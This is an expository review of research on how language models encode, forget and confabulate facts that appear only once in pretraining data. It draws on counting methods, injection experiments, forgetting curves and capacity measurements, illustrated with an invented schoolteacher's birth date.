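# How language models handle facts seen only once in training

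## What it means for a fact to be seen once

Large language models learn most of their factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a neural network learns to predict text drawn mainly from the web. Some facts appear in that text far more often than others. The capital of France appears on millions of pages, while a retired schoolteacher's birth date may appear in one local newspaper. Models often answer questions about such rare facts with confabulations, which are fluent, specific and false answers (most papers call them hallucinations). Many of these facts are also private details about real people. How a model handles them depends on how a single encounter with a fact changes the model. Measuring that change requires defining a single encounter, which is harder than it seems.

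### Pretraining and the weights

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Edith Varnham was born on 4 March 1931", about an invented schoolteacher. If the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.02, the loss at that point is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9; at a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss on the current batch of text, then goes on to the next batch. It doesn't store the sentence itself, so if the model can later supply Varnham's birth year, it does so from the changes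 made to its weights. Researchers call knowledge held in the weights parametric knowledge.

A model can also get a fact at answer time. Retrieval systems such as RAG and RETRO, which *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) groups together, search a store of text while the model composes its answer. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model's weights from its temporary internal states, which hold text from the prompt without changing the weights. Rarity is mostly a problem for facts stored in the weights. It matters less for facts supplied at answer time, since one good page is enough if the search finds it.

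An epoch is one full pass over the training corpus. Early large models were mostly trained for a single epoch, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), and developers moved towards reusing data as good human-written text ran short. The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for example, were trained for four epochs on about 570 billion unique tokens. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, judged by the loss on unseen text. That loss does not measure how much a second reading helps a model learn a single fact such as Varnham's birthday.

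"One epoch" is a loose description, because a model trained for one epoch may see a given web page seven times or more, or never. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, reports that the developers cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. They then used only 3.15 billion of those in the main training mix, with up to seven copies of the best ones. A later stage, midtraining, brought back some high-quality web pages and added questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages. The larger of the two Olmo models also stopped at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens, so it missed roughly the last 7% of its single epoch.

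### The long tail

Names in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, which means the name at rank *r* appears about *C*/*r* times, where *C* is the count for the most common name. Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 people, the most frequent of them 1,000 times. Rounding down, the second person gets 500 mentions, the tenth gets 100, and each person from rank 501 to 1,000 gets one. The top ten people account for 41% of the 7,069 total mentions, while the 500 people mentioned once account for 7%.

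Half of the people are mentioned only once, and they account for a fourteenth of the mentions, so it matters which share an author means. Theoretical work on false answers uses the second kind, called the singleton rate, which is the number of once-seen facts divided by the total number of fact statements.

A larger corpus still contains many names that appear only once. If the corpus grows tenfold and follows the same law, the people who had one mention will have between ten and nineteen, but the list will now have 10,000 names, 5,000 of which appear once.

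Real corpora mention some entities far more often than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the training corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, against 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Even Luxembourg is mentioned far more often than entities in the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition of the tail, because researchers variously measure rarity by token, entity or document.

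### Five ways to count to one

Suppose a newspaper puts Varnham's obituary on its website. The page names her four times and gives her birth date in one sentence. A mirror site copies the page. A former student writes a blog tribute that names her twice and words the date differently: "Edith Varnham arrived on the fourth of March, 1931." A developer then trains a model for two epochs on a corpus that includes all three pages.

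| What one counts | Corpus as collected | After removal of the mirror copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string (the obituary's sentence) | 2 | 1 |
| Documents that give the date | 3 | 2 |
| Statements of the fact, in any wording | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions of the entity (Varnham) | 10 | 6 |
| Exposures over two epochs | 6 | 4 |

An exposure is one training update on text that states the fact, so each document here yields two. The number of documents equals the number of statements in this example, but the two would differ if the blogger repeated the date in a photo caption. A once-seen fact, which theory papers call a singleton or monofact, is a fact that the training data state exactly once, counting every wording. Varnham's birth date is not a once-seen fact in either column, even though a search for the obituary's sentence in the cleaned corpus would return a count of one. If the blog were also removed,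 the date would become a once-seen fact, but it would still have two exposures.

The right-hand column also assumes that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, catches the mirror. A filter for exact copies of whole documents would miss it if the mirror site had added its own header, so the *Olmo 3* pipeline followed its exact filter with one for near-identical pages. No such filter catches every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that different definitions of a duplicate can all be valid and still leave copies behind. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that heavily filtered corpora still contain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat each other's content.

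Whether the blog post counts as a repeat of the obituary may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compares the gradients of web texts with those of altered versions, including translations. A text's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's weights. As models grow more capable, the gradients of a text and its translation become more similar. Training a large model on the blog post may therefore be close to training it on the obituary again, whereas for a small model the post is mainly a different text.

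An entity's count can also combine mentions under different names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a corpus mentions an entity from how often it uses each name for it. For example, a corpus can mention someone hundreds of times by their married name but almost never by their maiden name.

### How researchers count, and miscount

Exact matching is the method that takes the least effort. Infini-gram, a public search index over open training corpora, counts the occurrences of any token sequence in milliseconds, and *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) extended this kind of search to 46 terabytes of web text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) explains that these counts are lower bounds, because a curly quotation mark or a shifted line break makes a different sequence. Long passages are undercounted most,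 and a 140-word paragraph from a classic novel typically returns zero even though the corpus certainly holds many copies of the book. A malformed query or an overloaded server can also return zero, so Nik Khah began every batch of searches with the first words of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if the search didn't find them. The OLMo-2 index also omits data from the short final stage of training.

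Even for a single name, a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore the count. *Counting Clues* (2025) handles this by searching for four forms of each term at once. Near-copies are harder to correct for. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found them spread very unevenly over the Pile, a widely used open corpus, so researchers cannot adjust for them with one constant factor. These errors hardly matter for a fact with ten thousand mentions. But when the count is one, a single missed copy means the true figure is twice as high, and researchers can mistake text that a model saw many times for text it learned from one exposure.

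To find a fact in any wording, researchers usually search for documents that mention both of the things it connects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then checked 300 question–document pairs by hand. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. If that rate held for facts with a count of one, the counted document would not state the fact in two out of three cases. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero as a probable linking error, which is sensible but also discards the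 cases in which the fact never appeared in training.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) narrowed the window to a single sentence. This excludes many passing mentions, but a sentence that names both entities still counts even if it doesn't say how they are related. The method also misses statements that use a pronoun instead of a name, such as "She was born on 4 March 1931", which are common in obituaries. The curve they fitted to their results puts accuracy at about 12% for facts with a count of zero. Lucky or educated guesses may explain this, since the test was multiple choice, but so may statements that the matching missed.

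*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) annotates mentions of entities across the whole English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "she" or "the team". It combines hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference resolution, which works out what such words refer to. More than 97% of the passages it retrieved for an entity were about that entity. In the same test, the figure was 84% for a search for the standard name and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and added every known alias, since "Buffalo" also matches the city and the animal. The annotation took five days on eight high-end processors, for a corpus less than a thousandth the size of OLMo-2's training data.

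Nearly all of these methods miss translations. Kandpal and colleagues, for one multilingual corpus, counted only the English part. But *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that models trained further on Persian text could answer some Persian questions about entities that the text didn't mention, apparently using what they had learned in English.

How rare something is also depends on the corpus, more so for strings than for facts. Across 747 sentences from classic novels, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between counts in the OLMo-2 corpus and counts in the Pile. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents per quiz question and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five corpora. Part of this gap arises because the sentences from novels cover a much narrower range of frequencies. Still, a sentence that appears once in one large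 web corpus may well appear ten times in another, whereas a rare fact will probably be rare in both.

### Observing and injecting

An observational study takes a finished model, counts facts or strings in its training data and compares the counts with the model's behaviour. It can use large models and real text, so it shows how models behave in practice. But frequency never varies alone, because frequent sentences also tend to be famous or simple. The effects of these other properties can be mistaken for memory. For example, Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences from novels and found that models almost always predicted the original more easily than the edit. The gap was the same, within noise, for originals with one copy in the training data as for those with a hundred, so it reflected the novelist's better choice of word rather than memory of the sentence.

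In an injection experiment, researchers choose in advance how many times a text appears in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained matching models with and without the insertions. They first deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that texts assigned zero copies would be absent from the training data. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference between biographies inserted once and those left out is the effect of one copy. Other researchers invent the facts they test. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 200 to 300 short documents per fictitious entity in each language, with test questions that never enter the training data.

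Injection experiments are less realistic than ordinary training runs. The largest Hubble models have 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Inserted texts were always kept whole, while ordinary documents were sometimes split across two training sequences. An injection experiment can prove that an exposure changed a given model, for a given kind of text, but it can't measure how many facts in a real corpus have the same effect.

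Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy. On questions that had only a few, both models did badly, so removing the documents could make little difference. For facts seen once, the causal evidence therefore has to come mainly from experiments that inject new facts into the training data.

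Suppose a count confirms that Varnham's birth date appeared once in the training data. The first question is whether the model stored the date, which researchers call encoding. They test for it by giving the model the start of the obituary's sentence and checking whether it supplies the date. The second is whether the model can recall the date when the question is worded differently, such as how old Miss Varnham would be today. The third is whether a model that can't recall the date abstains, by admitting ignorance or declining to be specific, or makes one up. A wrong date alone doesn't show whether the model never saw the right one, saw it but didn't store it, or stored it but can't recall it.

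## What one exposure changes, and how it fades

Suppose Edith Varnham's obituary appears in only one batch of a training run. The update on that batch makes the model slightly more likely to predict her birth date, and later updates on other text undo most of that gain. Whether the model still encodes the date when training ends depends on how large the first change was and how much of it remains. Researchers have measured both, mostly by inserting new text into training runs whose data order they control.

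### One update, step by step

The first OLMo models trained on batches of 2,048 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 4.2 million tokens per batch. For each batch, the training program averages the loss over every position and computes the gradient of that average. The sentence with Varnham's birth date fills perhaps ten of the 4.2 million positions.

Those ten positions do not have equal influence. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1. If the model gives "on" a probability of 0.95 after "Edith Varnham was born", the gradient's magnitude is only 0.05. If it gives "1931" a probability of 0.02, the magnitude is 0.98. Most of the sentence's influence therefore comes from the tokens to which the model gave a low probability,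 and these usually contain the fact.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, spreads this influence over many steps. OLMo's optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights using a running average of gradients, called momentum. At each step, AdamW keeps nine-tenths of the old average and adds one-tenth of the new gradient. The obituary's gradient therefore contributes 10% of its strength at the first step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. About half of its total contribution reaches the weights within seven steps, and about 99.5% within 50. These figures leave out AdamW's rescaling of each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

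The date therefore usually keeps getting more probable for several training steps after the model trains on the obituary. Meanwhile, gradients from other text move many of the same weights in other directions. Once the obituary's gradient no longer contributes to the weight updates, nothing offsets those changes and the probability falls.

### Measuring the rise and the fall

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, recorded this process step by step. They took checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo models after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. They then resumed training on the original data and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times in identical form, and 40 ten times in different paraphrases,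 with 100 steps between exposures. Training then continued for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

For each passage, the researchers prepared 15 unfinished sentences, called probes, and tracked the log-probability of the correct ending. Five probes repeated sentences from the passage, five paraphrased those sentences, and five required the model to combine several statements. Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability on all three kinds of probe, but it then declined. The increase was largest for the exact wording and smallest for the combinations, so one exposure can make a fact more probable even in wordings the model was not trained on.

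Chang and colleagues defined two measures. Write ℓ for the log-probability of the correct ending, and call its highest value in the 50 steps after an exposure the peak. Effectivity is the gain from one exposure:

effectivity = ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

retainability(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] ÷ [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

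Suppose the log-probability of "1931" rises from −3.9 to −3.5 after the obituary and later falls to −3.8. The effectivity is 0.4 and the retainability is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. The probability of the year rises from 2.0% to 3.0% and then falls to 2.2%, so the model would probably have answered wrongly throughout.

Effectivity, or how much a model gains from one exposure to a passage, was highest on the first exposure, and higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. It didn't improve with training: a model gained no more from a new passage after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than it had after 170 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, falls during training and might have hidden an improvement, so the researchers repeated the test at a constant rate and got the same result. They suggest that more data helps mainly because it gives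 the model more exposures to more facts.

### When the gain runs out

Retainability fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, it followed a nearly straight line. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though a straight line on such a plot is strictly a logarithmic decline:

retainability(*t*) ≈ *a* × log(*τ*/*t*)

Here *a* is the decay constant, the slope of the line, and *τ* is the time at which the line reaches zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* ranged from 0.14 to 0.26.

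The published values of *τ* are in units of "log(Tokens)", and the logarithm appears to be base 10. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the value for exact wording after ten identical exposures is 11.02. As a natural logarithm, this would mean 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of one batch, which is impossible because the gain was still visible after 1,500 steps. In base 10, it means 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. The decay constant also fits base 10, since a loss of 0.25 per tenfold increase in steps adds up to 1.1 between step 1 and step 25,000, which is close to the whole gain.

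The fits for that checkpoint convert as follows:

| Exposures | Probe | Decay constant | Gain reaches zero after (tokens) | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical | Exact wording | 0.25 | 105 billion | 25,000 |
| Ten identical | Paraphrase | 0.25 | 95 billion | 23,000 |
| Ten identical | Combination | 0.20 | 209 billion | 50,000 |
| Ten paraphrased | Exact wording | 0.21 | 234 billion | 56,000 |
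| Ten paraphrased | Paraphrase | 0.23 | 87 billion | 21,000 |
| Ten paraphrased | Combination | 0.15 | 759 billion | 181,000 |

Based on the first row, about 60% of the gain would remain after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget varied text more slowly than identical copies. The decay constants are mostly consistent with this, but the difference is small on paraphrase probes, where the fitted gain even reached zero slightly sooner after varied text.

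The researchers fitted the decay constants in these rows only to passages with ten exposures, though passages shown to the models once showed the same rise and fall. If single exposures fade at the same rate, the gain from one mention lasts for roughly 100 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint, or about 7% of a run of 1.5 trillion tokens. At the late checkpoint, it lasts for 389 billion tokens (about 26%) by the fit for identical copies and exact wording, because the learning rate is lower and each later update overwrites less. On this estimate, by the end of the run the model would retain no trace of most facts it had seen only once.

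### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues generalize from the fits, hypothesizing that gains build up if a fact comes up again before its last gain has run out. Each exposure then starts from a higher level, until the model gives the fact as its answer. If the interval between exposures is longer than *τ*, each exposure starts again from nothing, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. They call *τ* the learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models do badly on the long tail.

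The researchers measured log-probability during 1,000 steps of injections and 1,500 steps of forgetting. The threshold of 25,000 steps is about 17 times as long as that forgetting period, so small errors in the slope have large effects. With the same starting point and a decay constant of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the line would reach zero after more than 300,000 steps. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, since past *τ* it makes retainability negative, as if reading a fact eventually made it less probable than before. The researchers did not test intervals longer than the supposed threshold or check what the models answered. They caution that the true threshold may differ from the fitted zero point and probably varies between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the data.

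Batch size affects the estimate too. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had more effect, as expected, because a passage made up a larger share of the update. But the gain also faded faster. For identical copies and exact wording at the middle checkpoint, the zero point dropped from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. They take this as evidence that large batches protect facts, but most of the drop comes from counting in tokens rather than steps. A small batch holds a sixteenth of the tokens, so 2.8 billion tokens is still nearly 11,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the large batch. In steps, the gain lasted a little less than half as long, rather than a thirty-seventh as long. For a corpus of fixed size, though, tokens are the unit that matters, because they measure how much text the model can read before it forgets.

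### A single exposure in a real training run

In a later experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) followed single exposures for much longer. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, when the learning rate falls steadily to zero. They matched real documents in pairs, flipped a coin to choose one from each pair, and substituted it for a piece of the original data. They compared this run with the developer's own, which used the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions. The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. The model had seen neither document in these pairs before, and it read one of the two exactly once during the rerun.

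At the end of the stage, the single exposure had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2.2% more probable. At that rate, a probability of 0.02 for "1931" would become 0.0204, although a surprising token may gain more than an ordinary one. The document that the model had read gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures. Papers inserted 32 times gained 0.73 per token, about 31 times as much as papers inserted once, which supports the idea that knowledge builds up through many small gains.

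Banaei and colleagues compared the two runs every 1,000 updates. The difference between them was close to zero before a document was inserted, jumped afterward, and then declined. Of the peak difference, 68% remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Since both models were training on identical text during the decline, later training must have overwritten the trace. The full decline is larger than these figures show, because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the exposure, when the fastest part of the decline was probably over.

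These measurements partly test the extrapolated zero points. For OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would be gone after about 40 billion tokens from the middle checkpoint and 60 billion from the late one, again for identical copies and exact wording. In the OLMo 2 run, documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates were followed by 42 to 50 billion tokens of training and still kept 21% of their measured peak. The straight-line extrapolation would leave little or nothing by that point. The falling learning rate may explain some of the difference, since late updates could hardly overwrite anything. Even so, the evidence fits a long, slow fade better than a fixed point at which the fact disappears.

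In the same experiment, papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had read many other papers of the same kind. That is nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being inserted. A rise in a statement's probability therefore doesn't show that the model read it, unless we can compare the rise with that of similar text the model didn't read.

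Further training does not necessarily erase what remains of the effect. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the developer's full post-training recipe, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained. A model can also stop giving a fact in its answers while keeping much of what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact after another, using repeated statements of each. For earlier facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any test question, about 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. This training was far more concentrated than a single mention in pretraining.

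### Dilution and timing

A single mention competes with more text in a larger corpus. Wei and colleagues varied corpus size in their Hubble experiment. They trained core models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each size on both a 100-billion-token corpus and a 500-billion-token corpus. They inserted the same texts into both corpora, with up to 256 copies of each text. The insertions total 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the small corpus and 0.016% of the large one.

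With the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every test, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. The number of updates helps explain this. Training takes 48,000 updates on the small corpus and 238,500 on the large one, so four copies of a text are about 12,000 updates apart in the small corpus and 60,000 in the large one. A text inserted once is followed by an average of 24,000 updates in the small corpus and 119,000 in the large one. A model trained on a larger corpus has therefore usually read a one-off fact longer ago, and the dilution result can't separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of that delay.

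In a second set of runs, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of position. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them on the researchers' tests. This was true even of texts with 256 copies, which the model had read about once every 47 updates for 12,000 updates. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run. The researchers published forgetting curves only for the texts with 256 copies, so readers can only infer from these how memory of a single copy fades. The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training. By the same logic, a developer who wants a model to keep rare facts should place them late.

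Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also state as a general rule that data seen later in training has more influence on a model. In the OLMo 2 run, however, the final effect of a single exposure hardly depended on when it occurred. Documents inserted before update 4,000 gained 0.084 per token at their measured peak and kept 21% of that gain. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022 at their peak and kept 82%, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018.

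The learning rate probably explains why the two experiments differ. In OLMo 2's final stage it falls to zero, so late documents barely change the weights. In Hubble it never drops below a tenth of its maximum, so late texts still change the weights substantially, and there is little training left for that effect to fade. A model is more likely to retain a fact if it sees it at a fairly high learning rate with little training afterwards, and facts seen late meet both conditions only under some schedules.

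Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained models also show that frequency is only part of the explanation. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Throughout training, the model kept learning some facts and forgetting others, even among facts mentioned about equally often. It learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. One plausible reason is that facts learned then had the least time to be overwritten.

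Despite dilution and forgetting, one copy can be enough to change an answer. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a test question with its answer once raised accuracy on PopQA and on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy mostly didn't improve on questions that weren't inserted, so the models had learned the particular items rather than the general skill. A small rise in an option's probability can change a multiple-choice answer when two options are almost equally likely. The inserted text also closely matched the test format, so the result is evidence that the models stored the items, not that they could recall them in a different wording. The copies fell at random points in training, so those near the end may account for much of the average gain.

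### Surprising facts last longer, and leak

The results so far are averages, and some facts last much longer than others. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 8B three kinds of passage during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). One kind contradicted common knowledge, one placed the same keywords in a sensible context, and one scrambled the words of the contradictory passage. The model could still predict many of the keywords from the contradictory passages more than 10,000 steps after those passages last appeared. It forgot the sensible and scrambled versions much sooner.

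Surprise alone can't explain this pattern. Improbable tokens produce strong gradients, but the model quickly forgot scrambled text, which is full of them. To be remembered, a fact apparently has to be both unexpected and coherent. The evidence comes from only five contradictory facts, each with many variants, so the finding may not extend to ordinary long-tail facts such as Varnham's birth date, which is hard to guess but doesn't contradict anything.

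In the same experiments, one test showed the model a variant of a contradictory fact once every 1,200 steps. Each presentation made the keywords more probable, and the gain lasted until the next one. Batch size accounts for most of why this gain seems far more durable than any in the OLMo runs. Each batch held only two examples, so the inserted passage made up half of its update. At that size, 1,200 steps cover 2,400 examples, little more than a single OLMo batch, and 10,000 steps cover about as many as ten OLMo batches. The comparison between kinds of fact is informative, but the step counts don't carry over to pretraining.

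Facts that lasted also affected answers to unrelated questions. One contradictory passage stated that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago. After training on it, the model used the digits of 79 in answers about how fast mammals ran, how far they travelled and how much DNA they had. The sensible and scrambled versions affected unrelated answers much less.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this effect, which they call priming, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords, including one text that linked the colour vermilion with joy. They trained a model on each text separately, then gave it unfinished sentences on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. They defined the priming score as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over these sentences.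 After training on the text about joy, the model gave vermilion as a possible colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

The best predictor of this leakage was how probable the keyword had been in its passage before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread to other answers, while more probable ones mostly didn't. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. To test whether low probability was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the worst passages, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. In another test on PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of weight changes cut priming by a median of 96%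 and left memory of the text largely intact. It is unclear why this works. Leakage grew in step with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Leakage may also cause some confabulations. A model asked about a teacher whose birth year it never read might answer "1931" because it once read about Varnham. No one has shown that a single mention in pretraining can do this. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues presented each text 20 to 40 times in batches of eight, though as few as three presentations, spaced 20 batches apart, produced the pattern. One mention has far less weight in a pretraining batch of thousands of sequences, so any leakage from it is probably too small to detect for an individual fact.

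## How model size and capacity decide which rare facts are kept

A model has a fixed number of weights, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Researchers express this limit, the model's capacity, in bits per parameter. One bit distinguishes two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so 16 bits can single out one of 65,536. Whether a model keeps Varnham's birth date depends on its capacity, on how many bits it stores from one exposure, and on how much other text competes for the same weights.

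### Measuring capacity

To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They turned the attributes into short biographies and trained GPT-2 models only on these. The attributes were random, so the researchers knew how many bits each one contained. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and each person's attributes totalled 47.6 bits. They then added up the trained model's loss on the attributes. A model has stored all 16 bits of a birth date if it gives the right date a probability of 1, and two bits fewer if it gives it a probability of 1/4.

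After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, with 704 bits of information in each sequence. They then calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions save when the data is compressed. By this measure, models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels, using a procedure adapted from Morris and colleagues.

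These estimates differ partly because the researchers count different things. Morris and colleagues include every fraction of a bit, while Nguyen and colleagues count only sequences up to the rarest one that the model predicts with 90% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the capacity the model uses for the wording around the facts.

The number of exposures also matters. In one set of runs by Morris and colleagues, the two largest datasets had four and eight million sequences. With four million, the model saw each sequence about 500 times and stored about 80% as much as it did from smaller datasets. With eight million, it saw each sequence about 250 times and stored about 55% as much. The rarest sequences in the 12-layer runs by Nguyen and colleagues appeared only about 40 times.

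### How many birth dates fit

At 16 bits per date, and ignoring the cost of storing names, the results of Allen-Zhu and Li convert as follows for a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Training data | Bits per parameter | Birth dates stored |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only, 1,000 exposures each | 2 | 125 million |
| Biographies only, 100 exposures each | 1 | 62 million |
| One part biographies to seven parts junk, 100 exposures each | 0.05 | 3 million |

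The third row is closest to real pretraining, where most text is unrelated to the useful facts. Junk text cut the capacity for useful facts to a twentieth when the model saw each fact 100 times, to a third at 300 exposures, and to about three-quarters at 1,000. Other text therefore mainly displaces the facts that a model sees least often.

Real corpora also contain far more text than models can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens.

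The table has no row for facts seen once, for which the number would be far lower. The average gain that Banaei and colleagues measured after one exposure was about 0.03 bits per token. If a birth date takes five tokens, it would gain 0.16 bits, about 1% of the 16 bits it needs. Even if the date's tokens gained several times the average, the model would still have stored only a small fraction of the date. The first obstacle for a fact seen once is therefore how little the model stores from one exposure, even when it has spare capacity.

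### Learning to memorise

Larger models store more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found for OLMo. Their larger memory doesn't obviously explain this, since having room for more facts in total doesn't mean storing more each time. Larger models may instead have less to memorise because they are better at language. Nguyen and colleagues removed this possibility by training models on coin flips, where skill at language doesn't help.

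The researchers generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits and sampled them according to Zipf's law. The models, some with 12 layers and others with one, had to predict each bit from the bits before it. The researchers counted a sequence as memorised when a model first reached 90% accuracy on it, and recorded how many presentations that took.

Larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, even though these data had no patterns to exploit. Within each model, rarer sequences also needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number fell roughly as *k*^−0.7, where *k* is the sequence's rank, so a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. Rare sequences reached the threshold later in training, which suggests that the models were getting better at memorising.

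The researchers estimated how fast this improvement was. Suppose a presentation at step *t* adds *r*(*t*) bits, and the model memorises sequence *k* at step *τ*. By then, the sequence must have collected 100 bits:

(share of presentations that go to sequence *k*) × [*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*τ*)] ≈ 100

The share falls as 1/*k*, so the sum in brackets must grow in proportion to *k*. The measured counts imply that *τ* grows only as *k*^0.3. The sum therefore grows as *τ*^3.3 and the rate *r* as about *τ*^2.3, so each doubling of training time would make a presentation about five times as effective. For one-layer models the exponent is nearer 6, though the estimate is very sensitive to small errors. The growth eventually stops, but later in larger models. The calculation ignores forgetting, but forgetting can't easily explain the trend because it should make rare sequences need more presentations.

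A more direct test was to replace all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. Nothing in the old sequences could help predict the new ones, so the models must have learned something general about storing sequences. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation.

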